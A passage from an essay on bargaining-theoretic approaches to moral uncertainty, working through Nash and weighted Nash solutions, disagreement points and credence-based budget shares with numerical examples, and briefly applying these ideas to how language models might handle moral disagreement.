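Roth showed that we can replace Pareto optimality with the simpler requirement that both parties end up better off than with no deal. Suppose a rule picked a point z although some point t was better for both. If we shrink the two scales until t lands where z was, the shrunken set lies inside the old one and contains z, so by the fourth condition the rule must still pick z. But by scale invariance its choice should have shrunk too, which is a contradiction. So a rule with the other properties never picks a point when another is better for both.

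Both proofs rely heavily on the fourth condition, which is also the easiest to doubt. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite Luce and Raiffa's objection that a party's best possible result sets its level of aspiration, so removing that result might reasonably weaken its claim. Nash defended the condition by arguing that two people who would accept a deal when more options were open should be willing to agree beforehand to ignore the other options.

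Weighting the outlooks means giving up Nash's symmetry condition, since outlooks with credences of 0.9 and 0.1 should not gain equally when their bargaining positions are otherwise identical. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, derived the weighted rules from Nash's other three conditions. These rules raise each outlook's gain to the power of its weight, so dividing an outlook into identical copies that share its weight does not change the result. An outlook with weight 0.4 and gain g contributes g^0.4, and two copies, each with weight 0.2, together contribute g^0.2 × g^0.2 = g^0.4.

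Slightly different variants of an outlook also cause no problem in the case where the parliament failed, in which ten kinds of utilitarianism with nine delegates each lost to egoism, which had ten delegates. Suppose each variant scores its own charity at 1, the other charities at 0.9 and keeping the money at 0, while egoism scores keeping the money at 1 and giving it away at 0. The formula then gives keeping the money a probability of 0.1, the same as if the ten variants were one outlook.

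The weights can also be interpreted as each party's chance of making a proposal. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, describe a family of models in which chance picks one party to propose in each round, and each rejection carries a small risk of ending the talks for good. As that risk approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution weighted by those chances. A parliament that drew a delegate by lot before every proposal could therefore end up near the formula's answer, which partly supplies the missing rules. The support is less secure with three or more outlooks. Anbarci and Sun note that in a related model, where parties take turns making offers, convergence then requires a smooth frontier of efficient deals. Lotteries over a short list of options usually produce a frontier with corners.

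### A lie, a silence and the truth

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a three-option case in which bargaining and the random draw come apart. To put it in terms of the doctor and her dying patient, suppose she can tell the comforting lie, tell the full truth, or say nothing unless he asks. These are their numbers:

| Option | Comfort outlook | Duty outlook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lie | 1 | 0 |
| Silence | 0.7 | 0.7 |
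| Full truth | 0 | 1 |

At equal weights, drawing an outlook at random produces the lie half the time and the full truth half the time, so each outlook gets 0.5 on average. Bargaining selects silence, which gives each outlook 0.7. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report that silence beats every other option and every lottery as long as the comfort outlook's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7.

At weights of 0.9 for comfort and 0.1 for duty, the random draw averages 0.9 and 0.1. Bargaining no longer selects silence for certain. Let q be the probability of silence, with the lie taking up the rest. Comfort then scores 1 − 0.3q and duty scores 0.7q, and the product is largest where

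0.27 / (1 − 0.3q) = 0.1 / q

which gives q = 1/3. The doctor lies with probability two thirds and stays silent with probability one third, for average scores of 0.9 and about 0.23. The duty outlook does more than twice as well as under the random draw, at no cost to comfort. But the doctor still has to roll a die. Nash had allowed for this in 1950, when he wrote that a fair bargain might be "an agreement to use a probability method".

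The graph gives the same result. The lotteries between the lie and silence form a straight line, which reaches 1 for comfort and 7/3 for duty when extended to the axes. If these end points were the outlooks' favourites, drawing one outlook at random would give averages of 0.9 × 1 for comfort and 0.1 × 7/3 for duty, which is the bargained result. Weighted bargaining is therefore random dictatorship in an imaginary situation with a wider range of possible outcomes, whose frontier touches the real one.

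Anbarci and Sun turned this into a theorem for two parties. They replace Nash's other conditions with a guarantee that each party does at least as well as in a lottery over who gets their way, with the weights as probabilities. Only the weighted Nash solution satisfies both this guarantee and the independence condition. In the generous situation, the lottery already lies on the frontier, so only one choice meets the guarantee, and the independence condition then requires the same choice in the real situation.

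In their lottery, however, the loser gets only its disagreement value, while a real draw can leave it with more. Suppose comfort's favourite scores 1 for comfort and 0.5 for duty, duty's favourite scores 0 for comfort and 1 for duty, and the weights are equal. A real draw gives comfort an average of 0.5 and duty an average of 0.75. With d at zero, the formula selects comfort's favourite outright, so duty gets 0.5 instead of 0.75.

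The formula also depends on honest scores. An advocate can't gain by multiplying all of an outlook's scores by a constant, but can gain by misreporting how they compare with one another. At equal weights, if comfort's advocate claims that silence scores only 0.4, the formula returns silence with probability 5/6 and the lie with probability 1/6. By the true scores, this raises comfort's expected score from 0.7 to 0.75 and lowers duty's from 0.7 to 0.58. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes, which is about as strong as assuming that delegates in a parliament can't be dishonest.

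For people who dislike leaving moral decisions to chance, Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a version in which the agent works out the bargained lottery and then takes its most probable option. (One of the three finds randomising plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".) For the doctor whose outlooks are weighted 0.9 and 0.1, that option is the lie. The duty outlook's score falls to zero, below the 0.1 that a plain random draw would have given it. Removing chance from the final step removes the minority's share whenever no full compromise exists, as does counting votes after promising a lottery.

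### The logarithm and moral risk

The option with the largest product also has the largest logarithm of the product, so the rule amounts to maximising

Σ p_i log(u_i(x) − d_i)

This is expected choiceworthiness, but using the logarithm of each outlook's gain. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8. So an outlook that already does well has to gain more points to make up for a loss to one that does badly.

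Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this aversion to moral risk, and they illustrate it with two acts and a fair coin. Act a scores 2 on the first outlook and 1 on the second if the coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Act b scores 2 on the first and 1 on the second however the coin lands. With equal credences and a common scale, both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. But act a averages 1.5 on each outlook, while the value of act b depends on which outlook is correct. The weighted product is 1.5 for act a and about 1.41 for act b, so act a ranks higher under the formula.

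The caution applies only to uncertainty about which outlook is correct. Suppose one act is certain to score 1.5 on both outlooks, while another scores 3 on both if a fair coin lands heads and 0 on both if it lands tails. Both acts average 1.5 on each outlook, so they tie, even though the second has an even chance of being worthless on both.

In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) groups the formula with other methods that maximise an expected logarithm. One is Kelly betting, in which gamblers choose their stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth and so never risk all of it on one uncertain outcome. Garrabrant justifies Nash bargaining as maximising the geometric average of expected utility over "your uncertainty about your identity" (quoted in *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*). Someone who doesn't know which of the parties they will turn out to be averages over the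 possibilities by multiplying instead of adding. This explains the form of the rule, but it doesn't show that multiplying is the right way to average, and a defender of expected choiceworthiness would deny that it is.

The logarithm also causes a problem when an outlook's gain is zero. In her slides on the parliamentary model, Greaves points out that the formula gives almost no guidance if you have any credence, even one per cent, in an outlook such as nihilism, on which all options are equally good. That outlook's gain is zero whatever you do, so every product is zero and every option ties. You could leave such outlooks out of the calculation, but an outlook on which one option is only slightly better than another would still count in full, because the size of its scores makes no difference. Expected choiceworthiness on a given common scale doesn't have this problem, since an indifferent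 outlook adds the same amount to every option.

### Splitting a budget or tossing a coin for it

People torn between two causes often divide their money between them. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, James has a fixed budget and is unsure whether poverty relief or animal welfare does more good per dollar. Say he has $10,000, with credence 0.7 in an outlook that values only money spent on poverty and 0.3 in one that values only money spent on animals. If each dollar given to a cause does as much good as the last, maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires him to give the whole sum to one cause, unless the two tie. Under the Nash formula, he gives $7,000 to poverty relief and $3,000 to animal welfare.

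This apparent success for bargaining is limited, because the formula gives the same score to a weighted coin toss that sends all of James's $10,000 to poverty with probability 0.7 and all of it to animals with probability 0.3. Each outlook expects the same from the coin as from the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their money would be just as happy to toss a coin for all of it. They consider the defence that a large population of coin-tossers would produce roughly the same split overall, but reply that this addresses a problem of coordination between people. Greaves adds in her slides that the wish to hedge is just as strong when the uncertainty is about facts, where the formula doesn't recommend hedging at all.

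They conclude that expected choiceworthiness handles the case better, because it can also recommend a split if each further dollar does less good than the one before, and otherwise splitting is a mistake.

Diminishing returns would help the bargaining approach just as much. Suppose the good done for each cause grows with the square root of the money. Half the budget then does about 71% as much good as all of it, while an even chance of all of it is worth 50%, so the formula ranks splitting strictly above tossing a coin. It still gives $7,000 to poverty and $3,000 to animals. Expected choiceworthiness, with both outlooks on the same scale, gives them about $8,450 and $1,550. The coin objection therefore removes an apparent advantage of bargaining, but it doesn't show that bargaining handles the case worse.

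The preference for lotteries also violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which is unrelated to Nash's condition about irrelevant alternatives. According to this axiom, if you rank two options equally, you should rank any lottery between them equally with both. If the doctor has equal credence in both outlooks and can't stay silent, the lie scores 1 on one outlook and 0 on the other, and the truth scores the reverse, so each has a product of zero. A fair coin toss between them scores 0.5 on each outlook and has a product of 0.5, so the formula ranks the toss above both of its possible results. If the coin selects the lie and the doctor applies the formula again, another toss ranks higher than lying, so she has to commit to the first toss.

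Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this as an objection in itself, because any method that really differs from maximizing expected choiceworthiness has to break some axiom of expected utility. How much it matters depends on what the weights represent. If they are population shares, the toss at least gives each side a fair chance. But if they are one doctor's credences, the toss doesn't even hedge, because she still ends up doing what is best under one outlook and wrong under the other.

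### Putting the outlooks on a common scale

People originally looked beyond expected choiceworthiness because there was no exchange rate between outlooks, but there are ways to construct one. Range normalisation divides each outlook's scores by the difference between the scores of its best and worst options. Variance normalisation rescales the scores so that every outlook's scores have the same variance. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that equal variance most plausibly gives all outlooks an equal say.

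Range and variance normalisation can give different weights to the same objection. Suppose that, of ten options, one outlook condemns one and another condemns five, and neither draws any further distinctions. Range normalisation gives a condemned option the same penalty on both outlooks. Variance normalisation makes the penalty about 1.7 times as large for the outlook that condemns one option as for the other.

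Normalising the scores removes the effect of their original units, so bargaining is no longer the only scale-invariant method. Both normalisations also give the same answers for the doctor, because her two outlooks use the same three numbers. Each cell below gives the average score for comfort, then for duty.

| Comfort's weight | Random draw | Weighted bargaining | Normalised expected choiceworthiness |
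| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.47 | 1, 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.23 | 1, 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.02 | 1, 0 |

Bargaining and normalised expected choiceworthiness both select silence until comfort's weight reaches 0.7. Beyond that, a doctor who maximises expected choiceworthiness always lies, while one who bargains still stays silent some of the time, but less often as comfort's weight rises. From this point on, duty gets the bargain's whole gain over the random draw, because d is set at zero for both outlooks.

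There is always some exchange rate at which expected choiceworthiness permits the bargained choice. Garrabrant's sequence includes a general argument for this, which again rescales the outlooks so that each scores 1 at the bargain. For the doctor with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this means dividing comfort's scores by 0.9 and duty's by 0.233. The lie and silence then both have an expected choiceworthiness of 1, as does every lottery between them, while the truth has 0.43. Of these tied options, only the bargained lottery gives both outlooks the same score. However, the exchange rate depends on the weights and the available options, and you have to solve the bargaining problem to find it.

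Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate a well-known weakness of normalising with a grant-maker called Abdullah, who is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. One applicant proposes cash transfers to the poor, another proposes leaflets promoting veganism, and a third proposes eradicating a disease that harms humans and some animals. A fourth wants to study migraine by injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals.

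| Proposal | All species | Humans only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Rat experiments | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiments, so their application shouldn't affect which proposal wins. Suppose Abdullah's credences are equal and he normalises by range. With only the first three proposals, the all-species and humans-only scores each span 10 points, and disease eradication wins with an average of 1.2, against 1.0 for each of the others. When the fourth application arrives, the all-species scores span 70 points, so the differences between the first three proposals shrink to a seventh on that outlook. Cash transfers now win, at 0.571 to 0.557. Normalising by variance produces the same reversal.

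Bargaining has the same weakness if the disagreement point gives each outlook the lowest score of any proposal. With three proposals, that point is (10, 0), and disease eradication wins because its gains are 5 and 9. With four, the point is (−50, 0), and cash transfers win because the product of their gains is 60 × 10 = 600, compared with 65 × 9 = 585 for disease eradication, before taking the square root that equal weights require. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy, which works for both methods, is to ignore any option that is worse than another on one outlook and no better on the rest when measuring the spread of scores or finding the lowest ones.

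The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, because of its kind of moral risk aversion and because it can give different answers when you treat several decisions separately and when you treat them as one. The draft named fanaticism as the likeliest ground for resisting this verdict, since bargaining is somewhat less prone to it, though not immune. The published version (2024) leaves open which method is superior. In a passage that Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, it says bargaining is "not obviously superior" to expected choiceworthiness, but "neither is it clearly inferior". This more cautious verdict seems right, since the objection about risk aversion mostly cancels an apparent advantage of bargaining, and the objection about separate decisions is more serious.

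## What happens if the outlooks reach no deal

The Nash formula multiplies the outlooks' gains over the disagreement point, so it can't be used until that point is specified. If two people have $100 to divide and neither gets anything without a deal, they split it equally. If one of them would get $40 anyway, only the other $60 is open to negotiation, and the split becomes $70 to $30. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the disagreement point rules out any deal that some party likes less than having no deal, and that it strengthens parties that have little to gain from agreeing.

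Whether a seller has another buyer is a matter of fact, but moral outlooks have no real fallback if they reach no deal, so someone has to choose one for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would choose whichever fallback makes the whole theory give satisfactory verdicts. But if you choose a fallback because it produces the verdicts you wanted, those verdicts are no longer evidence for bargaining.

### One doctor, four disagreement points

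Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list three main candidates for what happens without a deal: each outlook's worst result, the random-dictatorship lottery, and whatever happens if the agent does nothing. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide by a research organisation that advises donors, adds another, in which the agent follows the outlook she finds most probable.

The doctor again has three options: lying, which scores 1 for comfort and 0 for duty; staying silent, which scores 0.7 for both; and telling the full truth, which scores 0 for comfort and 1 for duty. Comfort has weight 0.9 and duty 0.1. If doing nothing means saying nothing, silence is also the do-nothing point. Each cell gives comfort's score, then duty's.

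| Without a deal | Scores without a deal | Scores after bargaining | Chance of silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each outlook's worst result | 0, 0 | 0.90, 0.23 | 33% |
| Random-dictatorship lottery | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.95, 0.11 | 16% |
| She does nothing | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7 | 100% |
| The most probable outlook decides | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0% |

With the lottery as the disagreement point, a probability q of silence gives comfort a gain of 0.1 − 0.3q and duty a gain of 0.7q − 0.1. Both outlooks do at least as well as under the lottery if q is between 1/7 and 1/3, and the weighted product of their gains is largest when q is about 0.16. At that point duty gains only 0.013 over the lottery, compared with 0.133 when d is zero. The weights count twice, first in setting the odds of the lottery and then in dividing the gains. Comfort gets nine tenths of the most it could have gained, and duty gets one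 tenth of the most it could have gained.

Using each outlook's worst result as the baseline avoids this double counting but penalises outlooks that rate some option as a catastrophe. Suppose two outlooks have equal weight. Compared with doing nothing, option A is worth 3 to the first and 8 to the second, and option B is worth 5 to each. Multiplying the gains gives 24 for A and 25 for B, so B wins. But suppose the worst result is 1,000 points below doing nothing for the first outlook and one point below for the second. Measured from there, A wins, because 1,003 × 9 is larger than 1,005 × 6. Both options are enormous gains over the catastrophe for the first outlook, so the formula gives almost no weight to its preference for B.

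If no deal means doing nothing, any outlook that is content with inaction has a veto. In the table, the doctor would stay silent even if duty's weight were 0.001. It is also unclear what counts as doing nothing, since a doctor who leaves the room may send the patient a different message from one who sits quietly by the bed.

Vetoes protect minorities when the parties are language models. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a model play three representatives, each seeking the best payoff for its own group. With GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, all at one group's expense. When a single no vote meant that every group got a fixed payoff instead, only two offers passed, and both helped everyone. In 60 later games with Qwen3-Next-80B, the representatives approved all 37 offers that helped everyone. Each of the other 83 offers would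 have left one group worse off, and that group's representative rejected it.

But a veto doesn't ensure that the groups find a good deal. Two of the four possible plans in each game helped everyone, yet only 6 of the 60 games ended in such a deal. When Ali showed the model choosing the offer how many groups gained under each plan, the number of such deals rose to 31.

### Giving each outlook its own share

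For decisions about money, another possible disagreement point is that each outlook spends its own share. Lloyd reaches this proposal in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* by objecting to the lottery. A donor has credence 0.6 in an outlook that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours future generations. If the health outlook dislikes risk, so that its score is the square root of the fraction of the budget it receives, a 60% chance of the whole budget is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 36%, and it will accept a poor deal. The weighted Nash formula gives health only about half the money when the lottery is the disagreement point, and 43% when the disagreement point is each outlook's worst result. Lloyd sees no reason why an outlook should lose money for being cautious.

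Lloyd instead models each outlook as owning a share of the donor's resources equal to her credence in it. Each outlook can spend its share as it likes or make contracts with the others. In this case they have nothing to trade, so the donor gives 60% to health and 40% to future generations, regardless of the health outlook's attitude to risk.

Kaczmarek and colleagues, who include Lloyd, developed the idea into Moral Marketplace Theory. They use the Nash formula to decide which contract the owners would sign. Lloyd's earlier paper used a rule that needs only rankings. Each outlook ranks the efficient deals that all of them would accept over no deal. The outlooks then move down their lists at the same pace until some deal has appeared on every list. This rule can include outlooks that the Nash formula can't handle, such as those that judge a gamble mainly by its worst outcome.

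Contracts can also cover decisions made at different times. In one of Lloyd's examples, two outlooks with equal credence each control half of 100 units of money now and half of another 100 later. One cares most about something available only now, the other about something available only later. If each spends its own half both times, each scores 750. If the first outlook gets all the money now and the second gets all of it later, each scores 1,100. But the donor's credences may change in between. Lloyd doesn't want her past beliefs to bind her, and so thinks she should act at each point as if she had always had her present credences. An outlook she has largely abandoned therefore can't claim the money it was promised.

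Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that their theory "builds in" proportional giving as the default response, so it can't independently support the intuition that donors should split their money in proportion to their credences. The comparison with markets gives the shares a rationale, but markets presuppose ownership, and someone who favours expected choiceworthiness will deny that a credence of 0.4 amounts to owning 40% of a budget. Rethink Priorities find the picture more natural for organisations whose departments control their own budgets than for a single person.

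### Contracts about money

In a case that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Procreation, Jane is giving away her savings. She is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or malaria nets. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to each, the outlooks score the result as follows:

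utilitarian score = 10f − 10c + 3m

anti-natalist score = −10f + 10c + 3m

If the outlooks reach no deal, half the money goes to fertility and half to contraception. The two programmes cancel out, and both outlooks score 0. If all the money goes to nets instead, each outlook scores 3. The product of the two scores is 9m² − 100(f − c)², where f, c and m are the shares going to fertility, contraception and nets. This is largest when all the money goes to nets, so Jane should give everything to nets, even though neither outlook considers them the best charity.

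The outlooks need a binding contract to ensure that both halves go to nets. If the anti-natalist half goes to nets, the utilitarian outlook scores 6.5 by sending its own half to fertility and only 3 by sending it to nets. The anti-natalist outlook has the same incentive to send its half elsewhere if the utilitarian half goes to nets. If each outlook spends its own half as well as it can, they therefore waste all the money.

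With unequal credences, the outlook with the higher credence may refuse a full compromise. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines one outlook with £1,000 for saving lives and another with £1 for reducing the population. He suggests that the first may prefer to let the second counteract it slightly, and concludes that the two would then act separately. But the second outlook's £1 cancels only £1 of the first's, so both would gain by moving just those two pounds to something they both value. If Jane's credence in utilitarianism were 0.9, the outlooks would score 8 and −8 without a contract. Giving 80% to fertility and 20% to nets would raise the scores to 8.6 and −7.4.

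Deals are harder to find when the outlooks' favourite causes don't affect each other. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets donors divide a budget among moral outlooks. It gives each outlook its own share by default, and its makers report that bargains happen "somewhat rarely". As a rule of thumb, they expect outlooks to agree on a compromise only if each considers it at least half as good as its favourite.

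For two outlooks with constant returns, this rule is a little too strict. Suppose each has $100, and a compromise project is 0.9 times as good as the first outlook's favourite but only 0.2 times as good as the second's. If the first contributes $50 and the second $10, the project gets $60. That is as good as $54 spent on the first outlook's favourite and $12 spent on the second's, so both gain. Such a deal exists whenever the two ratings, here 0.9 and 0.2, add up to more than 1.

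An outlook may also have nothing to gain from any contract. Suppose George is saving for a car, and a charity asks him to donate the money. He mostly believes in a common-sense morality that permits either choice, but has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must give. The common-sense outlook gains nothing whatever George does, so every Nash product is zero. Kaczmarek and colleagues allow George to give either everything or only the fraction that matches his credence in Singer's view.

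This reduces the problem that a single indifferent outlook can make every option tie. The formula still ranks many options equally, but only those that leave every outlook at least as well off as it would be if it spent its own share.

### Lottery tickets for choices that can't be split

Some decisions involve nothing that can be divided between the outlooks. In Mining Safari, another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and both shafts are about to flood. You have enough bricks to block only one shaft, which would save the animals inside and leave the others to drown. You are equally torn between Singer's view that all these animals count equally and the philosopher Shelly Kagan's view, on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

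| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Giving each view half the bricks would kill every animal. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead give each outlook a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding equal to its credence, and let the outlooks make contracts before the draw. Without a contract, Singer's view expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15, and Kagan's expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If both promise to leave the shafts open whoever wins, they get 16 and 8. This contract is also the Nash solution, so you should block neither shaft, although both views consider some other action better. (In the story, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive if you block neither, which would make the scores 18 and 9 and the contract even more attractive.)

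The disagreement point here is the random-dictatorship lottery, which Lloyd had criticised for penalising caution. Lloyd answers part of this criticism by holding a separate draw for each indivisible item. If a donor has 100 such gifts to make, an outlook with credence 0.1 will probably decide about ten of them, and the result approaches a proportional split as the gifts become smaller and more numerous. A cautious outlook still bargains from a weaker position when there is only one choice to make.

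Kaczmarek and colleagues also depart from the weighted Nash formula by giving all outlooks equal exponents, since their credences already determine the tickets. In the doctor's case, comfort would then score about 0.93 and duty 0.17, instead of 0.95 and 0.11. They call the difference unimportant for their purposes, but equal exponents make the scores depend on how the outlooks are divided. Splitting the comfort outlook into two identical copies with credence 0.45 each lowers duty's score to 0.14. Under the weighted formula, such a split doesn't change the scores.

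Kaczmarek and colleagues' version without a final draw also applies here. Once the outlooks have made their contracts, the agent takes the most probable option, or any of the tied options if several are equally probable. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend this by arguing that a theory for uncertain people should recommend a definite plan.

Without the draw, an outlook's influence depends too much on whether a decision can be divided, as money usually can. If a donor has a credence of 0.9 in one outlook and 0.1 in another, the second outlook controls a tenth of a divisible budget. But if the budget comes as 100 indivisible gifts and she decides each one separately, the first outlook's cause is the most probable recipient every time, so the second outlook gets nothing.

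### How an outlook with 1% credence can get its way

Kaczmarek and colleagues claim that bargaining resists fanaticism, both because the Nash solution ignores the scale of an outlook's scores and because every party has to find the result acceptable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had already shown that this protection is incomplete. Suppose there are two options, a, which the larger outlook prefers, and b, which the smaller one prefers. If both outlooks prefer b to the disagreement point d, the formula selects b for certain when

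p_2 / p_1 > [(u_1(a) − u_1(b)) / (u_1(b) − u_1(d))] × [(u_2(b) − u_2(d)) / (u_2(b) − u_2(a))]

where outlook 1 is the larger and outlook 2 the smaller. The first fraction on the right compares what the larger outlook loses by accepting b instead of a with what it still gains over having no deal. The second compares what the smaller outlook gains from b over no deal with what it gains from b over a. If the smaller outlook has 1% credence, the left side is 1/99. The condition can hold when having no deal would be a disaster for the larger outlook and wouldn't matter much to the smaller one.

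Suppose a dam is about to burst above a town of 1,000 people. Releasing the water into a meadow would save everyone but drown the insects there. A dangerous repair would save both the town and the meadow but kill five workers. If nobody acts, both will flood. The larger outlook counts human lives and the smaller one counts only insects, so the first fraction is 5/995 and the second is 1. Since 5/995 is less than 1/99, the formula selects the repair, and five people die for the sake of insects that the agent is 99% sure don't matter. The formula gives the outlook with 1% credence its preferred option whenever the repair would kill fewer than ten people, which is 1% of the number at stake.

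Whether the repair wins depends on the disagreement point. If that point is the random-dictatorship lottery, the larger outlook would reject the repair, and the insect-focused outlook would keep only its 1% chance of deciding. Using each outlook's worst result also prevents the repair from winning if you first discard options that are worse for one outlook and better for none, as inaction is here. If you leave inaction in, the worst results are the same as doing nothing, and the repair wins. Scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because multiplying the larger outlook's scores by any number leaves the fractions unchanged. Requiring everyone's consent doesn't prevent it either, because the larger outlook prefers losing five people to losing the whole town.

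Plant makes a simpler case for giving outlooks their own shares. An outlook with very little credence gets very little money, so it can't take over the budget. This is a better defence than scale invariance, but it assumes that a small share can do only a little harm. Suppose an outlook with 1% credence owns $100 of a $10,000 budget, and each dollar spent on its favourite cause undoes $50 of the other outlooks' work. The others would give up as much as $5,000 to have the $100 spent elsewhere, even if the small outlook made no threats and only meant to follow its principles. Rethink Priorities ask whether a bargaining model should permit extortion and, if not, how to prohibit it formally, but a ban on threats wouldn't be enough in this case.

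### What a language model does without a deal

Designers of AI systems also have to choose a disagreement point. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes it as the fallback for each agent that a designer must specify "and usually leaves implicit". *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which treats fairness between groups of people as a bargaining problem, uses the accuracy each group gets from an existing baseline model. The equivalent for moral outlooks would be to keep the current language model unless the outlooks agree on a better one. This favours the outlook the current model expresses, and an outlook that does badly under it will accept almost any change.

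If the outlooks can't agree on a single answer, a language model could refuse to answer, list the main views or pick one of them at random. No experiment has compared these options as disagreement points, so how they would work can only be inferred from the bargaining model.

Treating refusal as the no-deal outcome favours outlooks that mainly forbid things. Suppose the doctor asks a model what to do, and refusing to answer scores 0.1 for comfort, because the patient gets no help, and 0.6 for duty, because the model has not recommended a lie. At weights of 0.9 for comfort and 0.1 for duty, the Nash formula now selects silence, the full compromise, with certainty. It does so even though duty has only a tenth of the weight, because every other option that scores higher than refusal for duty scores lower than silence for comfort.

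*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats Overton pluralism (listing the reasonable views) and distributional pluralism (matching the distribution of people's views) as separate objectives. They would also be quite different disagreement points. A list can give a view that 1% of people hold as much room as one that 60% hold, so it favours small outlooks. It also leaves the decision to the user, which favours whatever the user already believed. A list is a poor result for an outlook on which some of the listed options shouldn't be open for discussion.

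A more ambitious fallback would be the neutral answer, which *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines as the one with the highest equal approval from two opposing sides. By the doctor's scores, the neutral answer is silence, whatever the weights. No other answer is better for both sides, so the outlooks would have nothing to negotiate if silence were the disagreement point.

Drawing one outlook at random seems the most neutral fallback, since each outlook's chance of being drawn is proportional to its weight. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves, within its model of alignment, that a single set of model parameters can reproduce the average effect of drawing one person at random and deploying that person's ideal model. It also proves that the resulting welfare can be lower than the best possible by an arbitrarily large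 factor, so the outlooks may gain a lot by reaching a deal.

However, a finished assistant doesn't sample outlooks in proportion to anyone's credences or to the outlooks' shares of a population. Suppose it gives the comfort outlook's answer 99% of the time and the duty outlook's 1%. Even if its developers use the intended weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the Nash formula, the bargain then selects silence with a probability of less than 2%, compared with 16% when the draw also follows those weights.

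## When negotiation beats the lottery and when it only reproduces it

When two outlooks rank two options in opposite ways, the Nash formula can produce the same lottery as random dictatorship. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove this for the case where the disagreement point gives each outlook its worst result. From that starting point, bargaining can do better than the draw only if there is a third option or a second decision.

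### Two options and nothing to trade

One outlook, with weight p, prefers option A, and the other, with weight 1 − p, prefers option B. The formula's result doesn't depend on the units of each scale, so we can score each outlook's favourite at 1 and the other option at 0. The disagreement point is then zero for both outlooks.

Every possible result is a lottery that selects A with some probability λ. It gives A's supporters an average of λ and B's supporters an average of 1 − λ, so the formula maximises

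λ^p × (1 − λ)^(1 − p)

The logarithm of this product peaks at the same λ, and its slope is

p/λ − (1 − p)/(1 − λ)

The slope is positive when λ is below p and negative when λ is above p, so the best lottery selects A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, just as drawing one outlook at random does. The same result holds for any number of outlooks if each has a different favourite and scores all the other options at zero.

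Rescaling the scores to 0 and 1 also removes information about how much is at stake according to each outlook. In Greaves's example about eating meat, the formula would therefore have you abstain only one time in ten, however seriously wrong eating it is according to the less probable outlook.

The result is harder to accept when a life depends on the draw. In a case that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Trolley, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push a man called George into its path. You have 10% credence in an outlook on which you should push him and 90% in one that forbids it. Dangling his legs over the track would save one stranger and leave George alive, but it is no compromise because it still violates his rights. No trade between the outlooks is possible, so bargaining results in a 10% chance of pushing him.

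The three philosophers disagree about randomising in this case. They expect critics such as Newberry and Ord to object that a random process shouldn't determine whether killing George is appropriate. If the draw favoured pushing him, you would have to kill him while 90% sure that doing so was seriously wrong. Under the version of their theory without a final draw, you would never push George, but in this case that version simply follows the more probable outlook. Taking inaction as the disagreement point also saves him, because the outlook that forbids pushing him then has a veto.

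### Where the gain comes from

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example Two Binary Choices adds a second decision. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. On the utilitarian outlook, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but reducing extinction risk matters far more. On the common-sense outlook, helping homeless people is slightly better than reducing extinction risk, but not killing matters far more. Each cell gives the utilitarian score, then the common-sense score.

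| | Kill one | Let two die |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny tosses a coin for each choice, all four combinations are equally likely. If she draws one outlook to settle both choices, she gets the top left or the bottom right cell. Both methods average 0 on each outlook. The single draw rules out the combination of killing one person and supporting homeless people, which is bad on both outlooks, but it also rules out the combination that is good on both.

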